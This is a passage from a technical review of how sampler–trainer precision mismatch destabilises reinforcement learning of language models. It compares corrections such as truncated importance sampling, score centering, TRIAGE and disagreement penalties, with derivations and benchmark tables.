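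The weights have no lower limit, because small weights cause almost none of the variance. In a trained MoE model, tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. Raising small weights is harmful, since they correctly reduce the influence of tokens that the sampler draws too often. When Yu and colleagues raised every weight to at least $(1+p)/2$, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 6.0%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. IcePop instead sets small weights to zero, which changes them much less because they are already small.

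The formula needs one adjustment for very confident tokens. At $p=0.9999$, the cap would be 1.0002, which differs from 1 by less than the precision of the stored log-probabilities, so storage errors could trigger it. Yu and colleagues therefore replace $1-p$ with 0.005 whenever $1-p$ is smaller than that. Without this adjustment, accuracy dropped to 29.0%.

The comparison covers three MoE models, with three random seeds per method. Each run trained for 87 steps on the 7,473 school-level problems in GSM8K. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

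| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| KPop (double precision) | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| TIS on answers | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| MIS on answers | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
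| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Calibrated importance sampling scored highest on all three models, beating the uncorrected runs by 1.3 to 3.8 points. It led the second-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and its own scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 across seeds. The tuning also favoured it, because Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the first model and left the competing methods at their default settings. On that model, every other positive value of $\lambda$ they tried scored below IcePop. The results on the other two models are fairer evidence, since they kept $\lambda$ fixed there.

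An additional experiment supports the idea behind calibrated importance sampling. A fixed cap of 1.13 cut the weights of 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% that the calibrated cap cut, but average accuracy was only 8.9%, so it evidently matters a great deal which tokens' weights are cut. However, the comparison roughly matches the number of tokens cut, not the total weight removed. More than four fifths of the tokens that the calibrated cap cuts are ones to which the trainer assigns a probability of at least 0.9, and each of these cuts removes little weight. Yu and colleagues' estimates of the error in the gradient also favour the calibrated cap, but by less, with a bias of 0.0064 compared with 0.0078 for a fixed cap of 2.

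The experiments provide little evidence about preventing collapse, because answers had at most 1,024 tokens, the runs were short, and even the uncorrected runs ended with higher accuracy than they started with. Training with the exact ratio was still unstable, as expected, with gradient norms that peaked at about 70, compared with 3 for the calibrated cap.

### What truncation gives up

Every method that truncates importance weights adds some bias to reduce variance. An example with two possible tokens, A and B, shows the effect of this bias. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.1 and the sampler gives it 0.02, so the exact weight for A is 5. Every answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, so a correct algorithm would on average leave the policy unchanged. A's effective frequency is how often the sampler draws it, multiplied by its weight.

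| Weight for token A | Effective frequency of A | Expected gradient for A's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Calibrated cap, 3.07 | 0.061 | −0.035 |
| Fixed cap, 2 | 0.04 | −0.054 |
| No correction, 1 | 0.02 | −0.080 |
| Mask, 0 | 0 | −0.090 |

The two caps remove only part of the pull towards the sampler. Masking A makes the pull slightly stronger than no correction does, because token B keeps its full weight and raising B's probability lowers A's. A baseline would weaken the pull in every row. When the sampler instead draws A too often, no weight reaches the fixed cap of 2, so the correction is exact. The error from such a cap therefore affects tokens that the sampler underrates, which are often unlikely tokens. Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, aims to cancel the pull directly.

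It is unclear how much harm this bias does in practice. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that two algorithms collapsed sooner with truncated weights than without, and they suspect that the caps weakened the signal from rare tokens. But Zheng and colleagues used a cap of 5 in all their stable runs, and Yu and colleagues got slightly better accuracy with a cap of 2 than with no correction on each of their three models. Tightening the cap adds bias but reduces noise, so the best value depends on how heavy the tail of the mismatch is, which can change during training.

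Masks also waste data. Dropping a token loses its training signal, and dropping an answer loses the signal from all of its tokens, including the many on which the engines agreed. If long or unusual answers are more likely to exceed the limit, the model learns from an unrepresentative sample.

Importance weights also leave the engines unchanged, so the gap between their log-probabilities can still grow. In Yu and colleagues' runs on the smallest model, the largest gap in a batch stayed near 10 without correction but reached about 27 with the calibrated cap, as the model became more confident. The corrected runs still learned more, but a cap that works early in training may not work later. *Beyond Precision* found that such corrections sometimes only postpone a collapse.

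## Is drift towards the sampler the cause, and does cancelling it suffice?

Capped importance weights leave part of the pull towards the sampler in place, and exact weights make the updates noisy. Marek and Ryabinin, of Together AI, argue that this pull is the main reason training collapses, and that an algorithm can remove it without importance weights. They started by asking why reinforcement learning is so much more fragile than supervised fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a model on text written by people or a different model, without correcting for the difference, and see no instability. Yet online reinforcement learning can break down even when the text comes from the same weights running in a slightly different engine.

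### Rewards that are stable offline and unstable online

If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the tokens in right answers and ignores the wrong ones. If a fixed sampler also generates all the answers, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on a collection of correct solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning differs in that some advantages are negative and the sampler keeps receiving new weights.

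Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and shifted the sampler's weights slightly away from the trainer's to create a controlled mismatch. They tested three reward schemes, each with a frozen sampler and with a regularly updated one. Training with the frozen sampler was stable only when rewards were 1 and 0. That scheme was the least stable of the three when the sampler was updated, and group-centred advantages, which mix positive and negative values, were the most stable.

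This reversal suggests that the offline and online failures have separate mechanisms. Offline, an algorithm that keeps penalising the same stored answers can push the log-probabilities of their tokens down indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Online, the sampler soon stops producing tokens that have become improbable, so the penalties end. Repeated penalties also can't explain the online failure because it was worst when no reward was negative.

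### Splitting the update into drift and signal

To find the second mechanism, consider the choice of one token after a given piece of text. Let $\pi(a)$ and $\mu(a)$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give token $a$, and $s_a=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)$ its score. The expected score under the sampler is $\bar s=\sum_a\mu(a)\,s_a$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the expected update splits into two parts:

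$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s_a]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_\mu(R,\,s_a)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The drift depends on the rewards only through their mean, while the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The drift's direction, $\bar s=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\mu(a)\log\pi(a)$, makes the sampler's tokens more probable under the trainer. A positive mean reward therefore adds some supervised fine-tuning on the sampler's output to every update. If the sampler and trainer assign the same probabilities, $\bar s$ is zero and the drift disappears.

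For example, suppose there are three possible tokens, to which the sampler gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the trainer 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. With respect to the logits, the score of the first token is (1, 0, 0) minus the trainer's probabilities, or (0.4, −0.25, −0.15). Averaging all three scores over the sampler's choices gives the sampler's probabilities minus the trainer's:

$$\bar s=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)-(0.6,\,0.25,\,0.15)=(-0.1,\;0.05,\;0.05).$$

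If every answer earned a reward of 1, this would be the whole expected update, as in the earlier example with two tokens. Suppose instead that the first token always leads to a right answer, with reward 1, and the other two always lead to wrong answers, with reward 0. The mean reward under the sampler is then 0.5.

| Expected update to the logits | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
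| Signal | 0.250 | −0.150 | −0.100 |
| Uncorrected update (sum of the two) | 0.200 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Correct update, with the trainer's policy writing the answers | 0.240 | −0.150 | −0.090 |

The uncorrected update still points in a useful direction and is only about a sixth too small. Over a long run, though, the $\bar s$ term can grow relative to the signal. With rewards of 1 and 0, the signal shrinks as the model learns to answer correctly, while the factor that multiplies $\bar s$ rises towards 1.

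### A teacher that moves with its student

Imitating a fixed teacher is harmless because it stops once the student matches the teacher. But the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the trainer, so each weight update also moves the sampler.

Suppose the sampler's rounding always lowers one token's log-odds by 0.2, and every answer earns the same positive reward. The trainer starts by giving the token a probability of 0.50, so the sampler gives it 0.45. If the sampler stayed there, the trainer would settle at 0.45 too. But once the trainer reaches 0.45 and the system copies its weights to the sampler, the sampler's probability drops to 0.40. After ten such rounds, the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.12.

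In this example, the difference in log-odds is still 0.2 at the end, so drift can ruin a policy even if the mismatch doesn't grow. Marek and Ryabinin cite Dong and colleagues as finding the same kind of feedback, but the loop Dong and colleagues describe makes the mismatch itself larger. The two mechanisms could combine if drift moves the weights into regions that amplify rounding errors more, but neither paper shows this directly.

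The example also assumes that the sampler's error always has the same sign. If the sign changed at random from one copy to the next, most of the movement would cancel. The argument therefore applies better to persistent distortions, such as those from coarse quantization (storage in a format with few bits), than to rounding errors that vary with the batch.

Group-centred advantages reduce the drift but don't remove it. They average zero over all the answers to a prompt, but the drift at each token depends on the average advantage given the text so far. If the model answers a prompt correctly half the time, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, the expected advantage is zero at the start of the answer. After a beginning from which the model succeeds 90% of the time, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the update pulls the trainer towards the sampler. After a mistake from which the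 model recovers 10% of the time, it is −0.8, and the update pushes the trainer away from the sampler. This happens even for tokens that don't affect the result, such as a choice between two synonyms.

Drift can also change entropy. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) considers samplers that spread probability less evenly than the policy (sharper) or more evenly (flatter). Adding the same positive constant to every advantage raises the policy's entropy when the sampler is flatter, as it is in the three-token example, and lowers it when the sampler is sharper. This may partly explain why some collapsing runs descend into gibberish and others stop exploring.

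### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's method, *score centering*, subtracts the expected score from the score of each sampled token:

$$\tilde s_a=s_a-\bar s,\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,\tilde s_a]=\text{Cov}_\mu(R,\,s_a).$$

The centred score averages zero over the sampler's choices, so the drift vanishes whatever text came before, and only the signal remains. In the three-token example, the update becomes (0.25, −0.15, −0.10), close to the correct (0.24, −0.15, −0.09). A small error remains because the covariance still uses the sampler's probabilities instead of the trainer's.

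Exact importance weights would give the correct update on average, but they depend on the sampled token and can be very large. The amount score centering subtracts from the score depends only on the preceding text, so sampling a rare token can't make it larger.

The idea is simple, but it would have been unnecessary or infeasible in much of the earlier work. In ordinary on-policy learning, the expected score is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. In many other off-policy problems, an algorithm can't add up the scores of all possible actions. A language model already computes a probability for every possible next token, which makes the sum feasible.

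Storing all those probabilities would still be too expensive. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which takes 608 kilobytes per position at 32-bit precision, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the sampler's 128 most probable tokens, the set $H$. For the rest, they use the trainer's probabilities, multiplied by a factor $\rho$ that makes the total equal 1:

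$$\rho=\frac{1-\sum_{a\in H}\mu(a)}{1-\sum_{a\in H}\pi(a)},\qquad\qquad \bar s\approx\sum_{a\in H}\big(\mu(a)-\rho\,\pi(a)\big)\,s_a.$$

The second formula needs no sum over the remaining tokens because the trainer's own expected score is zero over the whole vocabulary, so the part outside $H$ is the negative of the part inside it. If the system recorded only the first token in the example, $\rho$ would be 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the estimated expected score would be (−0.1, 0.0625, 0.0375). The true value is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), so the estimate is right for the recorded token and roughly right for the others.

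In practice, the approximation is much better than that. The 128 tokens covered more than 99.9% of the sampler's probability in all but the most heavily quantized experiment, where they covered 99.45% on average and 95.8% in the worst batch. Training with 128 tokens, or even 32, worked as well as training with the full vocabulary in every setting tested. Runs took at most 1% longer than with other methods when Marek and Ryabinin used a sampler they wrote themselves. vLLM and SGLang can also return the most probable tokens, but they did not measure the slowdown in either system.

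Score centering can also be combined with importance weights. If a rule such as truncated or masked importance sampling gives each token a weight $w_a$, the combined method uses $w_as_a-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_as_a]$. This removes the drift that truncation or masking would otherwise leave. With exact weights, the second term is zero, so centering has no effect.

Other researchers adopted the combination within months. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language model agents that learn when to message each other. In their exploration experiments, which used an 8-bit sampler and allowed a lag of up to four updates, they added score centering to IcePop's mask to correct the bias from dropping tokens. They compared ways of organising and rewarding the teams but did not compare corrections for the mismatch, so their results provide little evidence of how much score centering contributed.

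### Experiments with deliberately severe mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin compared score centering with nine alternatives, including uncorrected REINFORCE, exact token weights, TIS, MIS, GSPO and DPPO. All runs used REINFORCE with group-centred rewards and one update per batch, adding only the correction being tested. This isolates the effect of each correction but leaves out other safeguards that complete training recipes usually include. They kept the other methods at their published or standard settings, which may not suit such extreme conditions.

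The first set of experiments added a random offset to the sampler's weights and kept it fixed throughout training. Larger offsets made every vulnerable method collapse earlier. DPPO collapsed at about step 160 with the smallest offset, step 80 with the middle one and step 20 with the largest. TIS survived the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with the middle one and step 40 with the largest. With the largest offset, only score centering trained stably, either alone or combined with TIS or MIS.

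The other experiments used more realistic sources of mismatch. The KV cache in the table is the stored record of the text so far, which takes up much of the sampler's memory when answers are long. The trainer used BF16 in every quantization test.

| Model and source of mismatch | Score centering alone | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 8-bit integer (INT8) sampler | Among the best | Equally good: TIS or MIS with score centering. PPO and DAPO clipping collapse |
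| Qwen3-0.6B, sampler updated every 64 steps | Below the combinations | Best: TIS or MIS with score centering. PPO and DAPO clipping survive |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 sampler | About equal to the others | Uncorrected training reaches 58% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit (FP4) cache | 52% | TIS 51%; MIS collapses late, uncorrected training within 200 steps |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, INT8 sampler with 4-bit integer (INT4) cache | 30% | TIS 12%; all the rest below 5% |

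The contrast between the first two rows makes sense because clipping is designed for ratios caused by changes in the policy. Old weights produce such ratios, but numerical errors alter the ratios even when the policy has not changed.

The percentages for the 30-billion-parameter model are the share of answers the sampler got right during training. The decline from 58% to 30% is therefore partly due to heavy quantization weakening the sampler, and the figures don't show how well the trainer's unquantized model would perform. Comparisons within a row are fairer. In the harshest setting, score centering had four runs with different random seeds and TIS had three, but most of the other methods had only one, because Marek and Ryabinin added seeds only for the leading methods.

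### Do these results identify the cause?

Marek and Ryabinin conclude that their result "establishes drift as the cause of the instability". Their reasoning is strong, though limited. Score centering removes only the drift term from the expected update, without changing either engine or correcting any token's weight. Under severe quantization, this prevented collapse. It would not have done so if the main damage came from estimating the signal with the wrong probabilities, so the drift was evidently necessary for the uncorrected runs in those settings to collapse.

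A run without drift can still fail. Exact importance weights also cancel the drift on average, yet they failed with the largest weight offset and ended below 5% in the harshest quantization test, probably because very large importance weights add noise. A correction therefore has to cancel the drift without adding too much variance, and a badly chosen one can itself cause a collapse.

Score centering also can't correct for staleness. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, the trainer had time to move far away from it, and the signal then described which tokens were worth choosing under an old policy. Importance weights partly correct for this, which explains why combining them with score centering performed best. Marek and Ryabinin recommend using both whenever the trainer can move far before the sampler receives new weights.

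Whether drift also causes collapses under ordinary conditions is less clear. Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding natural mismatches severe enough to separate the best methods within a few GPU-hours, so they made the mismatch worse and used short runs as a stand-in for long ones. Runs with larger offsets collapsed earlier, which supports this substitution but doesn't show that drift is the cause, because any damage that builds up faster when the engines disagree more would produce the same pattern. The fixed offset also guarantees an error that persists from step to step, which is the condition that most favours the accumulation of drift.

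Answers in these experiments had at most 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one. Like token-level importance weights, score centering does not correct for the text before each token, so a method that suffices for answers of 1,000 tokens may not suffice for answers of 30,000.

The published curves plot accuracy, so they show when training fails but not whether drift built up beforehand. Measuring the expected advantage times $\bar s$ throughout an ordinary run would test the explanation more directly.

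Dong and colleagues' reweighting experiments provide some independent support for drift as the cause. Tripling the weights of unlikely tokens or setting them to zero makes the average weighted score nonzero, even when the engines agree, and so creates a kind of drift. Random weights leave the average at zero. This difference could explain why the mismatch grew only in the first two cases. The finding in *Beyond Precision* that a lower learning rate suppresses the mismatch doesn't show whether drift is the cause, since smaller updates would also accumulate less drift.

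### How fragile is training under mild mismatch?

Published reports seem to disagree about how much mismatch a run can tolerate. Marek and Ryabinin write that Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, found that training with 8-bit sampling was stable with only token-level importance weights, while Microsoft AI (2026) saw runs diverge despite using BF16 and trying to minimise the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin believe both findings are consistent with drift accumulating during training, so that a mild mismatch can also destabilise a run but takes more steps to do so.

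The two reports contradict each other less than this summary implies. Qiu and colleagues, a group at NVIDIA, found that an 8-bit sampler with TIS closely followed a BF16 run on the dense model Qwen3-8B-Base, and that accuracy fell without TIS. A first comparison on the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base also went well, although the mismatch grew steadily with both the 8-bit and the BF16 sampler. But in a later experiment on that model, the run with an 8-bit sampler, a BF16 trainer and TIS crashed. Its mismatch rose gradually and then jumped at about step 700, when the KL divergence passed 5 and accuracy and answer length dropped. A run with 8-bit numbers in both the sampler and the trainer stayed close to the BF16 run.

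This late crash is better evidence for accumulation than the stable result that Marek and Ryabinin cite, but it doesn't show that drift was what accumulated. Qiu and colleagues blame mismatches in expert routing, which they think build up as the policy changes, and they suggest routing replay or masking as stronger remedies.

Microsoft's report covers MAI-Thinking-1, an MoE model with a trillion parameters. Early in development, small numerical differences sometimes accumulated until a run diverged. The team then introduced its main stability measures: BF16 in both engines, routing replay and a way of making the trainer exclude the same unlikely tokens as the sampler. Collapses became less frequent afterwards. Because the divergence happened before these measures, the report is weak evidence that training diverges even when the mismatch is well controlled. It also can't isolate the effect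 of numerical error, because Microsoft's system trained on answers up to 40 gradient steps old, and the team changed its algorithm and infrastructure during the same period.

The report describes a failure that fits the theory of a moving teacher well. The sampler used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 97% of the probability. When the trainer still computed gradients over the excluded tokens, training diverged within a few steps. This truncation always makes the sampler sharper than the trainer. With positive expected advantages, drift would make the trainer sharper, and copying its weights to the sampler would make the sampler sharper still. Microsoft attributes the failure to the policies' disagreement in general, but training collapsed as quickly as one would expect from a large error that is always in the same direction.

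When training collapsed, Microsoft's team often could not recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint, because the instability was already present in the weights many steps before the collapse. Instead, the team took a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and used supervised fine-tuning to train it on about a million reasoning traces that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then continued from this new model, which had learned the skill from the traces without inheriting the damaged weights.

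Two further results concern 8-bit and 4-bit training. In *QuRL*, Li et al. used INT8 and FP8 samplers and found that they had to adapt the clipping range to the difference between the quantized and full-precision policies to avoid collapse in long runs. LMSYS (2026) reports almost overlapping reward curves for BF16 and five low-precision configurations on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a system designed to match the precision of the sampler and trainer. This fits the earlier evidence on matching formats, though *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* warns that other sources of instability remain.

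Answer length may help explain the remaining disagreement, which the number of steps alone does not. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with an FP8 sampler, no correction and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, and saw no collapse in 800 steps. Qiu and colleagues used the same model and sampler precision with a limit of about 20,000 tokens, and their run still crashed at about step 700 although they had added TIS. Zheng and colleagues set the limit at 32,768 tokens, and their uncorrected runs with an 8-bit sampler collapsed soon after they began. The experiments also differed in their optimisers, data and engines, so length may not be the whole reason, but a test with short answers can evidently make a sampler look safer than it is.

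## Can the objective keep the mismatch from growing?

Importance weights and score centering correct what the trainer learns from mismatched answers, but they don't directly reduce the mismatch between the two engines. Several groups have therefore changed the objective to keep the mismatch small. The new objective can remove the part of an update that increases the mismatch, or add a term that counteracts the increase. Such a term competes with the reward, so it can slow learning.

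An objective can limit the mismatch without including the sampler. When the *Ring-Zero* team removed the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, the log-probability difference between the training and inference engines grew without limit and training failed. With the penalty, training stayed stable. Because the penalty has no term for the sampler, it presumably helped by keeping the weights away from values that amplify rounding errors, but it also restrains useful changes to the model.

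In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead remove a source of error by excluding the least likely tokens at each position from the objective. They prove a bound on the disagreement between the engines' log-probabilities, and this bound scales with $1-p$, as in Yu and colleagues' relation. Excluding the tokens replaces occasional large errors with a small, bounded bias. The method excludes them whether an update would widen or narrow the disagreement.

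### When an update widens the gap

The direction of the update is the subject of work by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, from InfiX.ai and NVIDIA. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-probability gap of token $t$, the trainer's log-probability minus the sampler's. They measure the total mismatch in a batch by its *mismatch energy*:

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_t\delta_t^2.$$

An update adds up the tokens' scores $s_t$, each multiplied by a coefficient $g_t$, and takes a step of size $\eta$. In plain GRPO, $g_t$ is the advantage times a positive constant. If the sampler stays fixed during the update, each gap changes by approximately $s_t\cdot\Delta\theta$, so

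$$\Delta D\approx\sum_t\delta_t\,\Delta\delta_t=\eta\sum_t\|s_t\|^2\,\delta_t\,g_t+\eta\sum_{t\neq u}\delta_t\,g_u\,(s_t\cdot s_u).$$

The first sum contains each token's effect on its own gap. Since $\|s_t\|^2$ can't be negative, a token widens its gap when its advantage and gap have the same sign, and narrows it when the signs differ. The second sum contains the effects tokens have on one another because they share weights.

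| | Trainer's probability below the sampler's | Trainer's probability above the sampler's |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Narrows the gap | Widens the gap |
| Bad answer | Widens the gap | Narrows the gap |

Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the sampler gives it 0.20, so the gap between their log-probabilities is $\ln 0.5=-0.69$. If the token is in a bad answer, the update lowers the trainer's probability, say to 0.09. The gap becomes −0.80, and the token's energy (half the squared gap) rises from 0.24 to 0.32. If the token is in a good answer, the update might raise the probability to 0.11, which shrinks the gap to −0.60 and lowers the energy to 0.18. Importance weighting halves both updates, because the mismatch ratio is 0.5 in both cases, even though one update widens the gap and the other narrows it.

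However, the calculation keeps the sampler fixed, whereas a real system copies the new weights into the sampler after the update. In the bad answer, the sampler's odds for the token were 2.25 times the trainer's. If that factor stays the same after copying, the sampler's probability falls to 0.18 and the gap returns to −0.70, almost where it began. The derivation shows that the trainer moves away from the old sampler, but not that the mismatch is larger at the next step. For the mismatch to grow, the update must also change the weights in a way that increases the ratio between the two engines' odds.

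Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the sign rule by recomputing the same tokens' probabilities before and after single updates, again with the old sampler as the reference. In bad answers, they looked at the tokens to which the trainer gave less probability than the sampler did. The rule predicts that the gap widens for these tokens. On the dense model Qwen3-4B-Base, it widened for 48% of them, weighted by the strength of the predicted effect. Among tokens with gaps larger than 3, the share was 63%. On the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the share was only 25%, so the gap usually narrowed, contrary to the rule. The tokens' effects on one another or the replayed expert choices in that run may explain this. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore don't rely on the rule to predict single tokens in the MoE model.

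### Warning signs before a 4-bit collapse

They applied the analysis to training with NVFP4, a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs process natively. Both engines used it for weights and intermediate results in most of the network's large matrix multiplications. Matching the formats did not prevent collapse. The 4B run collapsed after 304 updates, and the 30B run ended at update 724, when its gradient norm was no longer finite.

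Under the sign rule, two groups of tokens widen their own gaps. The first is tokens in bad answers to which the trainer assigns a lower probability than the sampler does, and the second is tokens in good answers to which it assigns a higher one. Li, Zhang and colleagues divided the total absolute advantage of the first group by that of the second. On the 4B model, this ratio rose from 1.02 early in the run to 2.32 about 60 updates before the collapse. At that point at least 83% of gaps were still smaller than 0.05, so the usual statistics looked harmless. On the 30B model, the ratio rose from 1.34 to 1.85 while at least 92% of gaps stayed below 0.05. Close to the end of the 4B run, the gap was below −42 for one token in twenty, meaning that the trainer assigned almost zero probability to tokens the sampler had just produced.

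The ratio is less convincing as a measure of what the update does. It leaves out GRPO's division by answer length, so long answers dominate it. With the division included, the late values fall to 1.43 on the 4B model and 1.05 on the 30B model. The ratio also excludes the tokens that narrow their gaps. On the 30B model, the published shares imply that the two gap-widening groups together fell from about 42% to 30% of the total weight while the ratio rose. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio for one failing run of each model, so a designer can't yet tell how often it would give a false alarm in healthy runs.

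To see where in an answer the mismatch occurs, they also divided bad answers into 64-token segments and marked tokens with unusually negative gaps, using a threshold taken from early in each run. These tokens became rarer before the collapse, falling from 4.9% to 2.8% on the 4B model. On both models, the worst 5% of segments contained about a quarter of them. Shuffling the marked positions within each answer lowered that share to about 18%, so chance alone doesn't explain the clustering, but the clustering was already present early in the runs.

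Averaging over whole answers hides such clusters. On the 4B model, 97% of the bad answers with at least one heavily affected segment had an average gap within 0.05 of zero. Positive and negative gaps partly cancel in this average, but even the average absolute gap was below 0.05 in 52% of these answers. A filter based on whole-answer averages would therefore miss many of these answers.

### How TRIAGE changes the update

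TRIAGE starts from GRPO with truncated importance sampling and adds two components. The first, the *gate*, reduces the weight of tokens that would widen their own gaps in badly affected parts of bad answers. It checks each 64-token segment for two problems:

- If the average gap is below −0.5, the gate reduces the weight to 0.3, and if it is below −1.5, to 0.1.
- If one token has a gap below −6, the gate reduces the weight to 0.55, and if two or more do, to 0.1.

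The lower weight applies only to tokens with negative gaps. Tokens in the same segment with positive gaps keep their full weight because their updates already narrow the gap. The gate also doesn't lower the weight of tokens in good answers, since weakening their updates would suppress what the model is supposed to learn.

TRIAGE then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each answer. Suppose an answer has 640 tokens and the gate reduces the weights of 40 of them to 0.1. The average weight is then 0.944, so rescaling raises the 40 tokens to 0.11 and the other 600 to 1.06. The bad answer still counts as much as before, but more of the penalty falls on the other 600 tokens. Dong and colleagues warn against such unequal weights, though here the weights depend on the direction of the mismatch and not just on the token's probability.

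The second component, *repair*, counteracts the mismatch in good answers. When the trainer's log-probabilities in a 128-token segment are on average more than 0.03 below the sampler's, repair raises the trainer's probabilities for all tokens in the segment. The reward also raises the probabilities of tokens in good answers. It lowers them in bad answers, where repair would conflict with it, so TRIAGE uses only the gate there.

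A limit on the repair term stops extreme gaps from dominating the update. With the published settings, repair for an answer of average length is equivalent to adding at most about 0.0003 to an advantage whose typical size is about 1. Such a small term seems unlikely to matter much, unless it always pushes in the same direction and its effect builds up over hundreds of steps.

### Results in 4-bit training

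Li, Zhang and colleagues trained both models on the DAPO problems, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For runs that collapsed, the accuracy is from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.3% at step 600 | 72.4% at step 1,700 |
| 4-bit, no correction | 47.1% at step 300, then collapse | 65.9% at step 700, then collapse |
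| 4-bit with TIS | 50.8% at step 300, then collapse | 63.2% at step 1,700 |
| 4-bit with TRIAGE | 58.5% at step 600 | 71.0% at step 1,700 |

A stable run can still learn poorly. On the 30B model, TIS prevented the collapse but ended with a lower score than the uncorrected run had reached 1,000 steps earlier. TRIAGE did not slow learning in the 4B comparison. At step 300 it had reached 53.0%, higher than either of the other 4-bit runs.

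The extra calculations lengthened the trainer's update by 0.84%. With the larger of two batch sizes, 4-bit training with TRIAGE generated text 2.3 times as fast as BF16 and completed a full step 1.3 times as fast. A separate test measured the sampler alone, with settings tuned for each format and answers of fixed length. In that test, 4-bit generation was only 1.18 times as fast as BF16, so the speedup depends heavily on the workload.

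To test the components, Li, Zhang and colleagues took the 4B model after 300 steps with TRIAGE and continued training it in four ways. Full TRIAGE earned the highest reward. TRIAGE without repair kept the average gap small but earned less reward. Training also stayed stable with TIS alone, although TIS had failed when they used it from the start. Without any correction, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. TRIAGE therefore seems to matter most early in training, perhaps because it leads to weights that amplify rounding errors less.

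These comparisons don't test the central idea that the direction of an update matters as well as the size of the gap. Testing it would require a gate that reduces the weight of every token in the same segments, whatever the sign of its gap. If that gate worked equally well, the benefit would come from finding the bad segments rather than from the sign rule. The original gate's thresholds also suggest this explanation, since they make it respond only to severe gaps and not to the mild imbalance that appeared earlier.

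According to the theory, the gate acts closer to the cause of the growing mismatch than repair does, because it weakens updates that would increase the difference between the engines. But neither changes the rounding errors, and both act only once the trainer differs from the sampler by more than a threshold.

### A penalty on disagreement

In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counter the mismatch solely by making agreement between the engines part of the model's reward. They assume that a model can usually solve a problem in many ways, and that the engines agree more closely on some of them than on others. The method needs only the two engines' probabilities, so a designer doesn't have to know whether the mismatch comes from number formats, kernels or routing.

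The disagreement between the trainer and sampler on a token can be measured as the difference between their probabilities, the ratio of those probabilities, or the difference between their logarithms. Suppose the two give one token probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, and another token 0.6 and 0.5. The ratio is larger for the first token (2 compared with 1.2), but the difference in probability is larger for the second (0.1 compared with 0.001). A penalty on the ratio or the logarithms would therefore discourage the model from making useful but unlikely tokens more probable, while a penalty on the probability difference allows this. In one comparison that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, penalizing the probability difference gave the best scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

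The method subtracts the penalty from each token's advantage:

$$A'_{i,t}=A_i-\lambda\,\big|\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t})-\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t})\big|.$$

In the simplest version, $\lambda$ is always 1. The penalty aligns the trainer with the sampler only indirectly, by teaching the model to prefer tokens on which the two engines agree. For the earlier token, with a trainer probability of 0.10 and a sampler probability of 0.20, the penalty of 0.10 reduces the advantage, which pushes the trainer's probability down, further from the sampler's. If the probabilities were reversed, the same penalty would push the trainer towards the sampler. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, it lowers the advantage in both cases, even when the trainer's probability would have to rise to match the sampler's.

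A constant penalty prevented collapse, but the model learned much more slowly at first and ended with a lower score than it did with later versions of the method. Liu and colleagues think that when the mismatch is still small, the penalty trains the model to reduce it further at the expense of solving problems.

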